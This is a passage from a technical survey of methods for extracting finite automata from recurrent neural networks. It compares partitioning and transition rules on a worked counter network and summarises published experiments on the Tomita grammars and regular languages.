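| 0.96 | 24 to 32 |
| 0.97 | 33 to 48 |
| 0.98 | 49 to 98 |
| 0.99 | 99 and above |

The network accepts if |x| is below 0.25, which is a cell boundary, so all the numbers in a cell have the same label, accept or reject. The only accepting cell that the network reaches is 0.

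The transitions are harder to define. Cell 0.90 contains 9/10 = 0.9, for a count of 9, and 10/11 = 0.909…, for a count of 10:

- On a, count 9 moves to 10/11 and stays in cell 0.90, while count 10 moves to 11/12 = 0.916… in cell 0.91.
- On b, count 9 moves to 8/9 = 0.888… in cell 0.88, while count 10 moves to 9/10 and stays in cell 0.90.

Cell 0.90 therefore has two possible successors on each symbol. The network is deterministic, and the ambiguity arises only because hidden states for different counts fall in the same cell. Wang and colleagues describe the same effect in k-means when k is too small and two groups of hidden states that move to different places end up in one cluster.

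Smaller cells would separate 9 from 10, but a finite number of cells can't separate infinitely many counts. In other networks, even states within a tiny cell diverge. Kolen simulated a network with three hidden units and started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step, some points gave one output and some the other. After 50 steps, they had spread over the whole region in which the network's hidden state moves.

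Cohen and colleagues, by contrast, found no conflicting transitions in any of their experiments. They attribute this to continuity, since a continuous network moves nearby hidden states to nearby hidden states. But nearby states can still be in different cells, as the numbers for counts 9 and 10 are after an a, even though they are less than 0.008 apart. A more likely reason is that their networks had learned small regular languages and kept the corresponding hidden states well apart.

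### Following the first point

One way to settle a conflict is to choose a single hidden state to represent its cell. Omlin and Giles's search uses the first hidden state that reaches the cell. All transitions out of the cell start from that state, and the search ignores any hidden state that arrives later.

In the counter example network, the search reaches every count from −9 to 9. The first point it reaches in cell 0.90 is count 9. Reading a moves the network from there to count 10, which is in the same cell, so the automaton gets a loop. Reading b instead moves it to cell 0.88. Cell −0.90 behaves symmetrically, and the search ends with 19 states.

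This automaton is the capped counter from −9 to 9, one of the four smallest cover automata for n = 18. It is therefore right on every string of up to 18 symbols. Its first errors are at length 19, on a¹⁰b⁹ and b¹⁰a⁹. In a¹⁰b⁹, the tenth a follows the loop at cell 0.90, so the automaton doesn't count it.

Giles and colleagues note that the order in which the search follows its branches can change the automaton. Omlin and Giles consider such differences minor in general, because minimization turns many of the automata into the same one. But minimization does this only for automata that accept the same language, and the choice of which point represents a cell can change the language. If count 10 represented cell 0.90, b would lead from the cell back to itself, so the automaton would never count back down and would reject a⁹b⁹. No search order can produce that result in this network, because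 every string that reaches count 10 passes count 9 first.

Zeng and colleagues instead start from the center of each cluster, apply a symbol, and find the cluster center closest to the result. The network may never reach the hidden state at a cluster's center. For example, the midpoint of cell 0.90 is 0.905, which corresponds to a count of about 9.5. The symbol b moves it to 0.895, in cell 0.89, which the network never enters.

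### Taking the majority

If the hidden states come from a sample, each cell usually contains many points. Wang and colleagues count how often each symbol leads from one cell to another and keep only the most frequent successor. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* also starts from the most common transition.

For the example counter network, the sample is all 262,144 strings of length 18. The network reads an a in cell 0.90 8,768 times. In 6,408 of these cases the count is 9 and the network stays in the cell, and in the other 2,360 the count is 10 and it moves to cell 0.91. On b, it moves to cell 0.88 in 6,408 cases and stays in 2,360. The majority transition on each symbol therefore matches that of the first point. The cells beyond 0.90 are no longer reachable, and the automaton is again the capped counter with 19 states.

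A different sample can reverse the vote. On the string a¹⁰(ab)⁵, the count rises to 10 and then alternates between 11 and 10. The network goes from count 9 to 10 once but from 10 to 11 five times, so the majority vote sends the a-transition from cell 0.90 to cell 0.91. The sampled strings are therefore part of the definition of the target, even when the network and the cells stay fixed.

The minority transitions are also real steps of the network, not noise. In this example, the rule discards 27% of the observed transitions out of cell 0.90.

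### Keeping every possible transition

A third option is to keep all the successors, which makes the automaton nondeterministic. From cell 0.90, reading a then leads to both 0.90 and 0.91, and reading b leads to both 0.88 and 0.90. For the counter example network, this gives an NFA with 37 states, one for each cell the network reaches.

This NFA never rejects a string that the network accepts. While the network reads a string, its hidden number passes through a sequence of cells, and every step of that sequence is a transition of the NFA. If the network accepts the string, the last cell is accepting, so the NFA has an accepting path. This holds for any network, as long as every cell with at least one accepting hidden state is labeled "accept".

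The NFA is an over-approximation, so it may accept strings it should reject. It accepts a¹⁰b⁹ by staying in cell 0.90 for the tenth a and then stepping down nine times. It also accepts a⁹b¹⁰ by staying in that cell for the first b. It accepts every string of nine or more a's followed by nine or more b's, such as a¹⁰⁰b⁹. Its answers are correct for all strings up to length 18, because a path to a wrong acceptance needs nine symbols to reach cell 0.90 or −0.90, at least one to stay there, and nine to return. For longer strings, only its rejections are reliable.

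The guarantee requires every possible transition, including those never observed. In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) give each automaton state a box containing all its sampled hidden states. They merge states whose boxes have similar centers, as long as both accept or both reject. The resulting automaton accepts every sampled string that the network accepts, and usually others. But Slimi and colleagues warn that if the sample is too small, the automaton may also reject strings that the network accepts. They found no wrong acceptances or wrong rejections in their tests on the Tomita grammars, a standard set of seven small regular languages.

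Such a gap arises in the example counter network. In a sample of all strings up to length 10, the network reaches count 10 only at the end of a¹⁰, so the sample contains no transition out of count 10. Keeping every observed transition therefore gives the capped counter again, which wrongly rejects a¹⁰b¹⁰.

An NFA can also include too many transitions. The 37-state NFA uses only the hidden-state values that the network reaches. If we allowed every real number between 0.90 and 0.91, b would also lead to cell 0.89. The guarantee would still hold, but the NFA would have transitions that the network never makes.

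Some methods change the cells when they find conflicts. In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici keep every observed transition with its frequency and split the cells that have more than one successor, until the machine is deterministic on the sampled data. They applied this to a network that predicts the next word of a sentence. An early machine with five states had a 4% chance of going from "woman" to a state that predicts the end of the sentence. Ending the sentence there would be ungrammatical, and the network never made this error. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* splits a cell if at least two conflicting transitions are frequent enough, and drops rarer transitions. To split the cell, it trains a small classifier to separate the points involved.

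In the example counter network, splitting cell 0.90 into separate cells for counts 9 and 10 would move the conflict to cell 0.92, which contains counts 12 and 13. Repeated splitting would eventually remove every conflict from a finite sample, but no finite number of splits would remove them all from the network.

### Rounding after every step

The fourth rule changes the network instead of approximating the original, as the three rules above do. After each symbol, it replaces the hidden state with a fixed representative of its cell, and the next step starts from there. This rounded network has finitely many hidden states and exactly one successor for each state and symbol, so it is a DFA. No conflict can arise, and the extracted automaton matches the rounded network on every input.

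It may match the original network poorly. Suppose the example counter network truncates x to two decimals after every step and continues with the truncated number. The first a gives exactly 0.50. The second gives 2/3, which is truncated to 0.66. That corresponds to a count of 0.66/0.34 ≈ 1.94 instead of 2, and the third a adds 1 to 1.94. The errors accumulate on a⁵b⁵ as follows.

| Input so far | New x before truncation | Stored x | Count it represents |
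|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| aa | 0.667 | 0.66 | 1.94 |
| aaa | 0.746 | 0.74 | 2.85 |
| a⁴ | 0.794 | 0.79 | 3.76 |
| a⁵ | 0.826 | 0.82 | 4.56 |
| a⁵b | 0.780 | 0.78 | 3.55 |
| a⁵b² | 0.718 | 0.71 | 2.45 |
| a⁵b³ | 0.592 | 0.59 | 1.44 |
| a⁵b⁴ | 0.305 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| a⁵b⁵ | −0.364 | −0.36 | −0.56 |

The final |x| is 0.36, above 0.25, so the rounded network rejects a⁵b⁵. It only just accepts a⁴b⁴, where x ends at −0.23. Tracking the lowest and highest possible stored number for each count shows that the network classifies every string of fewer than ten symbols correctly.

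The four rules use the same cells but give these results:

| Transition rule | Automaton | Shortest error |
|---|---|---|
| First point | DFA with 19 states | length 19, accepts a¹⁰b⁹ |
| Majority, all strings of length 18 | the same DFA | length 19, accepts a¹⁰b⁹ |
| Every possible transition | NFA with 37 states | length 19, accepts a¹⁰b⁹ |
| Rounding after every step | DFA with at most 181 states | length 10, rejects a⁵b⁵ |

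The limit is 181 states because the stored number can't go beyond 0.90 in either direction. Reading an a at 0.90 gives 10/11, which truncation turns back into 0.90. The rounded network can therefore have many more states than the capped counter, but it makes its first mistake much sooner. Rounding represents cell 0.66 by 0.66, which introduces an error at the second symbol. The first-point rule represents the same cell by the exact value 2/3, so no error builds up until two counts share a cell.

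Zeng and colleagues observed the same problem in trained networks. When they added rounding to the feedback loop of a network that had classified its whole training set correctly, its accuracy on that set fell to 85%. The rounding thresholds did not match where the clusters had formed. *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction* similarly criticizes dividing the hidden states after training, because learning takes no account of the later division.

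To address this, Zeng and colleagues also rounded the hidden values during training. Each hidden unit passes on only 0.8 or 0.2, depending on which side of a threshold its value falls. For the language of strings without 000, the trained network used six hidden states, which reduced to the correct four-state DFA. Training took about 30% more passes through the data on average. Because the rounded network is the one in use, the extracted DFA describes it exactly, but it does not describe an existing network trained without rounding.

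### When the cells match the network exactly

A partition can also be faithful, meaning that its automaton gives the network's answer on every input. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* states the condition for discrete-time recurrent neural networks (DTRNNs) in general. It assigns each automaton state q a region X_q of hidden-state space. The regions must not overlap, but they need not cover the whole space. With g as the network's update function, there are three requirements:

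1. The initial hidden state lies in the region of the automaton's initial state.
2. For each region and each symbol, the network moves the whole region into a single region, the one to which the automaton's transition leads. In symbols, g(X_q, a) ⊆ X_r whenever the automaton goes from q to r on a.
3. All hidden states in a region get the same answer from the network, and it is the automaton's answer for that state.

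If these three requirements hold, the automaton matches the network on inputs of any length. The first ensures that the two start in corresponding states, the second that their states still correspond after each symbol, and the third that they give the same answer whenever the string ends. The two-state automaton that Blair and Pollack extracted for strings without a 0 is an example of such a match.

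The converse also holds if we consider only hidden states that the network reaches. Suppose a minimal DFA matches the network on all inputs. For each DFA state, take the set of hidden states that the network reaches on strings leading to that DFA state. These sets can't overlap, because strings that lead to the same hidden state are prefix-equivalent and so lead to the same state of the minimal DFA. The sets therefore meet all three requirements.

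A faithful partition of the reached hidden states therefore exists exactly when the network's language is regular. It may be hard to find, since the regions may have shapes that neither a grid nor k-means can reproduce. Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proved that a network performing a finite-state computation must organize its hidden states to mimic the states of the minimal automaton. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* adds that if the computation is robust, the regions have nonempty interiors, so they are more than scattered points. Proving the condition for a trained network requires bounding where entire regions go, which can't be done with a sample of points.

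An automaton can be highly accurate on the intended language without matching the network. Giles and colleagues trained networks on a language with a ten-state minimal DFA. The networks misclassified a small number of the 65,535 strings up to length 15, usually less than 1%, while the correct extracted DFA misclassified none, so it disagreed with the networks on the strings they got wrong. In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) therefore measure fidelity, the share of test strings on which the automaton and the network agree, separately from accuracy.

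The two-decimal cells of the example counter network meet the first and third requirements but not the second. Of the 37 cells the network reaches, 19 contain a single count and have one successor for each symbol. The other 18 contain several counts, and each has two successors on at least one symbol. No finite partition would meet all three requirements, because the network's language is not regular.

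## How the automaton changes with the number and shape of cells

Smaller cells give a better automaton for the example counter network, although no finite partition matches the network exactly. If we truncate x to one decimal instead of two, there are 19 cells, and the counts from 4 to 8 all fall in cell 0.8. The first-point rule then puts a loop on cell 0.8 and produces a capped counter from −4 to 4, and keeping more decimals raises the cap.

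| Decimals kept | Cells | First counts to share a cell | States | Shortest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 4 and 5 | 9 | length 9 |
| 2 | 199 | 9 and 10 | 19 | length 19 |
| 3 | 1,999 | 35 and 36 | 71 | length 71 |
| 4 | 19,999 | 99 and 100 | 199 | length 199 |

The hidden numbers for counts c and c + 1 are about 1/c² apart, so cells of width w begin to hold two counts when c is near 1/√w. The number of states therefore grows roughly with the square root of the number of cells, so a hundred times as many cells give about ten times as many states.

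The placement of the cells matters as much as their number. If we draw one cell around each count from −8 to 8 and one end cell on each side for everything beyond, these 19 cells give the same 19-state automaton as the 199 cells of equal width. We can draw them only because we know how the network counts. For a trained network, we would have to find good boundaries without that knowledge.

### Seven trained networks at two resolutions

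Blair and Pollack measured how the automaton grows in networks that had learned from examples. They trained one network on each of seven sets of strings that Tomita published in 1982, each of which fits a small regular language. Every network had two hidden units and 17 adjustable parameters. After every symbol, they rounded the hidden state to the nearest point on a 200 × 200 lattice covering the square of possible hidden states, and they repeated the analysis with a 500 × 500 lattice. For each lattice, they recorded the largest automaton obtained by repeatedly subdividing the set of reached points.

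| Network and the language behind its training strings | States at 200 × 200 | States at 500 × 500 | States in Tomita's automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1: only 1's | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| N2: repetitions of 10 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| N3: no odd run of 1's with an odd run of 0's later | 272 | 808 | 5 |
| N4: no 000 | 2,052 (later 4) | 7,248 (later 4) | 4 |
| N5: even number of 0's and even number of 1's | 21 | 7 | 4 |
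| N6: number of 0's minus number of 1's divisible by 3 | 7,123 (later 3) | 39,200 (later 3) | 3 |
| N7: 0's, then 1's, then 0's, then 1's | 264 | 806 | 5 |

The finer lattice has 6.25 times as many points as the coarse one, and the automata extracted on it for N2, N3, N4, N6 and N7 had between 2.6 and 5.5 times as many states. For N6, the number of states was about 18% of the number of points on the coarse lattice and about 16% on the fine one, so the automaton grew almost in proportion to the lattice. If the network had implemented a small finite automaton, the number of states should have stopped growing once the lattice was fine enough to show it. Blair and Pollack therefore read the growth as a sign that these networks had learned non-regular languages.

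The automaton extracted from N5 shrank instead, from 21 states to 7, apparently because the coarse rounding had introduced distinctions that the network doesn't make. N5's hidden states form no visible clusters, so a clustering method would have had little basis for grouping them. The seven-state automaton is still larger than Tomita's, which has four states. This suggests that N5 learned a different regular language that fits the same training strings.

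Further training changed two of the networks. N4 gave a small automaton after 400 passes through the data and N6 after 600, while N2, N3 and N7 still showed growth after 10,000. Blair and Pollack found the exact pass at which N4 changed. After 371 passes, its largest automaton on the fine lattice had 2,564 states. One pass later, it had four states and was the same automaton Tomita had found by exhaustive search. The weights had moved a distance of only 0.004. The network classified all its training strings correctly both before and after that pass, so training accuracy did not reveal the change.

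*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* describes a similar collapse in a network with 100 hidden units. The network learned to report whether the number of 1's so far was odd, training on all sequences of up to ten symbols. The automaton extracted after each pass over the training data first grew into a complete tree that fitted the data. When the training error reached zero, the automaton's states began to merge until a finite automaton remained. The network then also answered correctly on sequences of up to 10,000 symbols. The paper explains the merging by continuity. If two nearby hidden states should produce the same outputs on every continuation in the training data, moving them together can be the fastest way to reduce the training error. All 103,460 merged pairs of hidden states agreed on every future output.

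Blair and Pollack call their results strong empirical evidence, not a formal proof. One reason is that a rounded network always has a finite automaton, with at most 250,000 states on the fine lattice. Concluding that the original network has no finite automaton requires assuming that the growth between two lattices would continue on all finer ones, and N5 shows that a large automaton can shrink at higher resolution. The opposite error is also possible, since two lattices could give the same small automaton while the network distinguishes hidden states less than 0.004 apart, the spacing of the fine lattice. Blair and Pollack prove that a deterministic partition matches the network exactly, but the proof concerns the exact hidden states, which their computation only approximates.

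### Kolen's objection

Kolen argues that for some networks no resolution is fine enough. In a chaotic system, the distance between two nearby states grows exponentially until they could be anywhere in the region where the system moves. One of Kolen's examples repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part. Two numbers that start 0.001 apart are about 0.5 apart after nine steps, and two that start 0.000001 apart take 19 steps to get that far apart. A cell of any size therefore contains states that soon separate, and making the cells smaller only delays the separation.

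In the doubling example, a hundred times as many cells delay the conflict by only about seven steps. The counter example network isn't chaotic, and its hidden states separate much more slowly. The hidden states for counts 99 and 100 start about 0.0001 apart and reach 0 and 1/2 only after 99 b's, so a hundredfold increase in cells makes the extracted automaton correct on strings about ten times as long. But as in the doubling example, no number of cells makes all the automaton's transitions deterministic, so finer cells can fail to remove the conflicts even when the network isn't chaotic.

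Kolen adds that it is very difficult, and probably intractable, to tell a nondeterministic system with few states from a deterministic one with many. This makes the large automata for networks such as N2 hard to interpret, because they could reflect a large finite rule or no finite rule at all.

The objection also concerns the observer's choice of cells, since adding a third region in Kolen's circle example made the recorded language too complex for a context-free grammar. This argument has less force for an acceptor, because the readout already fixes which strings the network accepts. The choice of cells can change the extracted automaton but not the network's language. Someone who sees only the automaton may still mistake a product of the cells for a property of the network.

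Even clear clusters may have nothing to do with training. Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, ran an untrained network with two hidden units and random weights on strings of up to eight symbols from the Reber grammar, a small finite-state grammar. The hidden states still formed clusters. Each symbol maps the space of hidden states into a smaller region, so strings with the same last few symbols end up close together. The last two symbols also determine the state of the Reber grammar, so the clusters matched the grammar without any learning. Well-separated clusters are therefore weak evidence of a learned automaton unless the same method finds less structure before training.

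### When a fine enough grid works

Casey's result answers the argument from divergence for networks that compute a regular language robustly, so that small disturbances don't change their answers. As *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* states the result, such a network must keep its hidden states in disjoint closed regions that correspond to the states of a DFA. Nearby hidden states may drift apart within a region, but they still correspond to the same DFA state, so the drift never affects an answer.

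A fine enough grid can find these regions because finitely many disjoint closed regions in a bounded space have a smallest gap between them. If every cell has a diameter below that gap, no cell touches two regions. The first-point rule then starts from a hidden state in the correct region, and the network moves it into the correct next region. Cells in the same region accept the same continuations, so minimization merges them. The result is the minimal DFA, which matches the network on every input. If we round after every step, as Blair and Pollack do, the rounding error must also never push a hidden state out of its region.

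The grid may still need an enormous number of cells. For d hidden units with values between 0 and 1, q intervals per unit give cells of diameter √d/q, so q has to exceed √d/g. With a gap of g = 0.1, two units need 15 intervals each, or 225 cells. Fifty units need 71 intervals each, or more than 10⁹² cells. A search visits only the cells the network reaches, but there can be far too many of those as well.

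Casey's result and the divergence argument are compatible because they apply to different networks. In practice, nobody knows in advance which kind a trained network is, and the theorem doesn't give the size of the gap. We would expect a robust network to produce the same automaton on successive grids, but this agreement can't show that the last grid was fine enough.

Another approach is to train the network so that its hidden states stay together. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* penalizes the spectral norm of the weights, which limits how far one step can stretch the distance between two hidden states, and reports that this made extraction more robust. The extracted machines rewrite strings instead of accepting or rejecting them. In tests on real language data, they produced exactly the right inflection for 99% of unseen word forms in Chewa, 94% in Tajik and 38% in Tagalog.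 These figures measure accuracy on the languages, not agreement with the networks.

### Choosing the number of clusters

With k-means, the automaton depends on the number of clusters, k. Cohen and colleagues choose the smallest k that gives more than 99% agreement on validation strings. This rule favors small automata, and how small they are depends on the validation strings.

In the counter example network, suppose the validation strings are all 262,144 strings of length 18, and there is one cell per count, with an end cell on each side. Eleven cells give a counter capped at −5 and 5, which agrees with the network on 98.8% of the strings. Thirteen cells raise the cap to 6 and the agreement to 99.8%, so the rule stops there. The resulting automaton is wrong on 612 of the strings, and its shortest error, a⁷b⁶, has only 13 symbols. Matching the network on every validation string would take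 19 states. The six missing states matter only on strings that move far from balance, which are rare in a uniform sample.

Slimi and colleagues' method sets a distance d instead of a number of clusters k. It starts with a tree of the sampled prefixes and merges two states only if their hidden states are at most d apart. The data then determine the number of states, but the resulting automaton depends on d much as one built by clustering depends on k.

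Wang and colleagues tested how the number of clusters, k, affects extraction on the seven Tomita languages. They trained ten networks per language on strings of 3 to 15 symbols and ran k-means with every k from 3 to 15, for 130 extractions per language. On average, 75% of the extractions gave a DFA that classified all test strings correctly. The rate was 100% for the first language and 50% for the third. Accuracy was generally poor for k below 8. Some of those extractions could not have succeeded, because the correct extracted DFA for the third language has six states and three clusters are too few to represent it.

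Setting k too high did less harm than setting it too low, since minimization removes duplicate states. For the third language, networks with more than 20 hidden units gave the correct DFA for most values of k, while smaller networks did so for a narrower range. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger networks separate their hidden states better.

They also present their experiments as a reply to Kolen, because extraction succeeded for many random starting values of the hidden state. But each starting value belonged to a separately trained network. Kolen's objection is about two nearby hidden states within one trained network, and the experiments didn't follow such pairs. Their success on regular languages is consistent with Casey's result, but it doesn't show what happens in a network that has learned something else.

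A correct DFA for the language can also describe the network poorly. For the language of strings without 000, after 40 passes through the data, Wang and colleagues extracted a DFA that classified all 100,000 test strings of length 200 correctly. The network classified only about 1% of them correctly, although it was perfect on test strings of up to 15 symbols. The clusters had captured a rule that the network followed on short strings but no longer followed at length 200.

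A network may also make fewer distinctions than the minimal DFA. Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, trained networks on about 500 random regular languages, with 1,000 strings for each and minimal DFAs of up to 14 states. They fitted a classifier to predict the DFA's state from the network's hidden state. Its accuracy was not very high and fell as the DFAs got larger, and nonlinear classifiers did no better than linear ones.

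The accuracy improved when Michalenko and colleagues merged pairs of DFA states, each time choosing the merge that raised it most. It generally reached 90% after only a few merges relative to the size of the DFA. In a language of simple email addresses, for example, early merges joined two states that both read a run of letters from a to d, but at different places in the address. The merged automaton accepts every string the original DFA accepts and possibly more, so it over-approximates the language.

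This seems to conflict with Casey's result that a robust network must keep inequivalent states apart. The likely explanation is that many of these networks had learned their languages only approximately. In most of Muškardin and colleagues' networks, by contrast, a linear classifier could separate the DFA states perfectly. If a network has merged two states of the intended language, splitting its cells until they match the minimal DFA would make the automaton less faithful to the network, even though it would describe the language better.

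### Splitting a cell only when a string demands it

A grid and k-means both fix the cells before anyone has compared the automaton with the network. Weiss and colleagues instead change the cells during extraction. They use L\*, a learning algorithm that Angluin published in 1987, which asks for the answers to chosen strings and proposes the smallest DFA consistent with them. The method then works as follows:

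1. It builds an automaton from the current cells with the first-point rule and explores it side by side with the proposed DFA.
2. If the same cell corresponds to two different states of the DFA, it finds a continuation on which those two states give different answers.
3. It adds this continuation to the prefixes that led to the cell and runs the network on the resulting strings.
4. If the network contradicts the DFA on one of them, that string is a counterexample, and L\* uses it to improve the DFA. If the network agrees with the DFA on all of them, the cell is too coarse, and the method splits it.

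Suppose we use the two-decimal cells for the counter example network, which give the capped counter from −9 to 9 as the automaton. L\* might propose a capped counter with a different cap.

- **Cap 8.** The prefixes a⁸ and a⁹b both lead to cell 0.88, but the DFA is in state 8 after the first and in state 7 after the second, because it ignored the ninth a. The continuation b⁷ separates these states. The DFA accepts a⁹b⁸ and the network rejects it, so L\* receives this string as a counterexample.
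- **Cap 10.** The prefixes a⁹ and a¹⁰ both lead to cell 0.90, but the DFA is in states 9 and 10. The continuation b⁹ separates them, and the network agrees with the DFA on both a⁹b⁹ and a¹⁰b⁹. The method therefore splits cell 0.90.
- **Cap 9.** The DFA and the automaton from the cells are identical. No conflict occurs, and the method accepts a DFA that is wrong on a¹⁰b⁹.

Every split is based on strings that the network treats differently. However, the DFA and the cells may agree only because both have the same fault. In some of their experiments, Weiss and colleagues also check 100 random strings of up to ten symbols before accepting a DFA. That check wouldn't help here, since the first error occurs on a string of 19 symbols.

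The splits also change the shape of the cells. Weiss and colleagues train a support vector machine, a classifier that leaves a wide margin between two groups of points, to separate the hidden state that caused the conflict from the others in its cell. The boundary can be curved, and each split adds exactly one cell regardless of how many hidden units the network has.

They compared this method with k-means and with a grid on 180 networks trained on random regular languages. The networks were two-layer LSTMs and GRUs (a related type with gates) with hidden sizes of 50, 100 or 500. For k-means, they clustered 5,000 hidden states with seven values of k from 1 to 31 and kept the best DFA. The grid had two intervals per hidden unit, which makes at least 2⁵⁰ cells, or about 10¹⁵. The table gives averages over ten networks of hidden size 100, for languages with three symbols and ten-state minimal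 DFAs.

| Method | Network | States | Seconds | Agreement with the network at length 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting on demand | GRU | 23.3 | 14 | 100% |
| Splitting on demand | LSTM | 23.4 | 21 | 99% |
| k-means | GRU | 10.5 | 27 | 94% |
| k-means | LSTM | 12.0 | 63 | 74% |
| Grid | GRU | 103,488 | 500 (limit) | 100%, but only 6% of strings had a complete path |
| Grid | LSTM | 83,402 | 500 (limit) | 100%, but only 2% of strings had a complete path |

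The k-means automata are closest in size to the languages' ten-state DFAs, but they agree with the networks less often than the larger automata from splitting on demand do. With hidden size 500, splitting on demand returned ten-state DFAs, which agreed with the networks on all test strings. The k-means automata's agreement on strings of length 1,000 rose to 98% for GRUs and 89% for LSTMs. The grid did worse with larger networks. On the same languages at hidden size 500, its unfinished automata had no complete path for any tested string of 50 or more symbols.

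Splitting on demand doesn't work well when it starts from a single cell. Weiss and colleagues therefore make the first split divide the whole space along the ten hidden dimensions that differ most between the conflicting states. This creates 1,024 cells, far more than later splits do. When they left out this step and the random checks, the method accepted most of L\*'s first proposals, and average agreement with the networks fell to between 54% and 75%.

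In a harder test on languages with ten symbols and ten states, the networks reached only 74% to 79% accuracy. The final partitions averaged between 1,029 and 1,035 cells. The initial division produced about 1,024 of these, and conflicts between strings added only about five to eleven.

The extractions in this harder test did not finish. For LSTMs of hidden size 50, raising the time limit from 50 to 1,000 seconds increased the average DFA size from 116 to 810 states, but agreement at length 1,000 rose only from 85% to 90%. The automaton built directly from the cells stayed at about 160 states and 66% agreement. Weiss and colleagues therefore return the last DFA from L\* when time runs out, and use the cells mainly to search for counterexamples.

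The method behaves most like the counter example network on balanced parentheses, which also form a non-regular language. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM, each with two layers of 50 units, on strings of parentheses and letters. With nearly every counterexample, L\* learned one more level of nesting, up to a depth of eight. K-means with up to 100 clusters produced only automata that approximated balanced parentheses to depth three and accepted some unbalanced strings.

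The GRU classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly, but near the end of the extraction the method found an unbalanced string that the network accepts. The next DFA no longer described balanced parentheses to any depth, because the network itself did not always follow the rule.

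## How length bounds and cells are related

A grid or k-means groups hidden states by their position. We can also group together states that give the same answers on all continuations up to a length limit. That limit alone then defines the cells.

### Splitting cells by short continuations

Blair and Pollack build such a partition in rounds. The first partition, P₁, has two cells, one for the hidden states at which the network accepts and one for those at which it rejects. Each further round splits a cell if the same symbol takes its hidden states to different cells. With g as the network's update function, two hidden states x and y share a cell of P_{i+1} if and only if

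x and y share a cell of P_i, and so do g(x, a) and g(y, a) for every symbol a.

After i rounds, two hidden states share a cell exactly when the network gives the same answers from both on every continuation of fewer than i symbols. P₁ compares them only on the empty continuation. Each later round extends the comparison by one symbol, because the first symbol of a continuation leads to a new pair of hidden states, which the previous partition already compares on the remaining symbols.

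Blair and Pollack turn each partition P_i into an automaton M_i that keeps every possible transition. The rounds give the following results for the counter example network.

| Round | Counts with their own cell | Cells | M_i is right up to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 to 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | −4 to 4 | 10 | 9 |
| 10 | −9 to 9 | 20 | 19 |

After ten rounds, one cell contains all counts of 10 or more and all counts of −10 or less. Fewer than ten symbols can't bring any of these counts back to zero, so the network rejects on every continuation used to form the partition. The cell has two pieces at opposite ends of the number line, so no grid would produce it. It also causes the first error of M₁₀. After a¹⁰ the automaton is in this cell, and another a may take it to −9, because an a moves count −10 to −9. Nine more a's then lead to 0, and M₁₀ wrongly accepts a²⁰.

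For any network, M_i is right on all inputs of fewer than i symbols. At the start, every hidden state in the automaton's cell agrees with the network's own hidden state on continuations of fewer than i symbols. Each symbol read shortens this guaranteed agreement by one. After fewer than i symbols, it still covers the empty continuation, so the automaton gives the same answer as the network. For the example counter network, M₁₀ is right up to length 19, while the guarantee only reaches length 9.

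For N4, the network trained on strings without 000, the procedure ended in the third round. The second round separated the accepting hidden states from which reading 0 leads to rejection, and the third separated those from which reading 00 does. The resulting automaton, M₃, had four states and was deterministic. Blair and Pollack's proof that a deterministic partition is exact also shows that later rounds leave it unchanged.

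M_i can also be informative about strings of any length when the rounds never end. If all of its paths for a string end in accepting cells, the network accepts that string, because the network's path is among them, and the same holds for rejection. For N2, which seems to have learned a non-regular language, M₂ shows that the network rejects every string ending in 1. M₃ shows that it accepts every nonempty repetition of 10 and rejects every string ending in 110.

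If a round of splitting leaves every cell intact, no later round will split one, because each would apply the same test to the same cells. A plateau in automaticity gives no such guarantee, because automaticity depends only on inputs up to the length bound, while each round of splitting compares all the hidden states that the network can reach, including those it reaches only after very long inputs. If the network's language has m prefix classes, with m at least 2, splitting finishes by round m − 1, because every earlier round adds at least one cell. If the language is not regular, every round adds a cell.

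However, Blair and Pollack could run the rounds only on a lattice of rounded hidden states. In their computations, a round that splits no cell therefore proves something only about the rounded network.

### A bound on the whole input

A bound n on the length of the whole input leads to similarity instead. *Simplifying Nondeterministic Finite Cover Automata* (2014) compares two prefixes only on continuations no longer than n minus the length of the longer prefix.

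Similarity therefore depends on the prefixes' lengths as well as their hidden states. With n = 18, the prefixes a and aa are not similar, because a following b leads to acceptance only after a. The prefixes a⁹b⁸ and a¹⁰b⁸ lead to the same hidden states as a and aa, respectively, with counts 1 and 2. They are similar, however, because a¹⁰b⁸ already has 18 symbols, so only the empty continuation remains, and the network rejects both prefixes.

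A fixed limit on continuation length also avoids the earlier problem that a¹⁰ is similar to both a⁹ and b⁹, which are not similar to each other. The counts 9, 10 and −9 share a cell when the limit is eight and are in three different cells when it is nine.

We could guarantee that hidden states in the same cell are interchangeable up to length 18 by allowing 18 more symbols after every prefix. That takes 19 rounds and gives 38 cells, twice the 19 states of a smallest cover automaton. The extra cells separate counts such as 17 and 18, which an input of 18 symbols can reach, but only with too few symbols left to return to zero.

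### Keeping only the last l symbols

A length limit can also apply to the past, so that the automaton's state is the last l symbols. Control engineers use this idea to replace a continuous system with a finite one when a controller sees only a fixed set of symbols, such as a sensor's threshold crossings. The finite system is called the strongest l-complete approximation, and *Constructing (Bi)Similar Finite State Abstractions using Asynchronous l-Complete Approximations* (2014) uses l to adjust its accuracy. "Strongest" means that every other l-complete approximation of the system allows at least the same sequences.

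Schmuck, Tabuada and Raisch (2015), in *Comparing Asynchronous l-Complete Approximations and Quotient Based Abstractions*, explain the construction as a game of dominoes:

1. Collect every run of l + 1 consecutive symbols that the system can produce. Each run is a domino. Blanks stand for the time before the start.
2. Begin with a domino that is blank except for its last symbol.
3. Add any domino whose first l symbols equal the last l symbols of the one before, and repeat.

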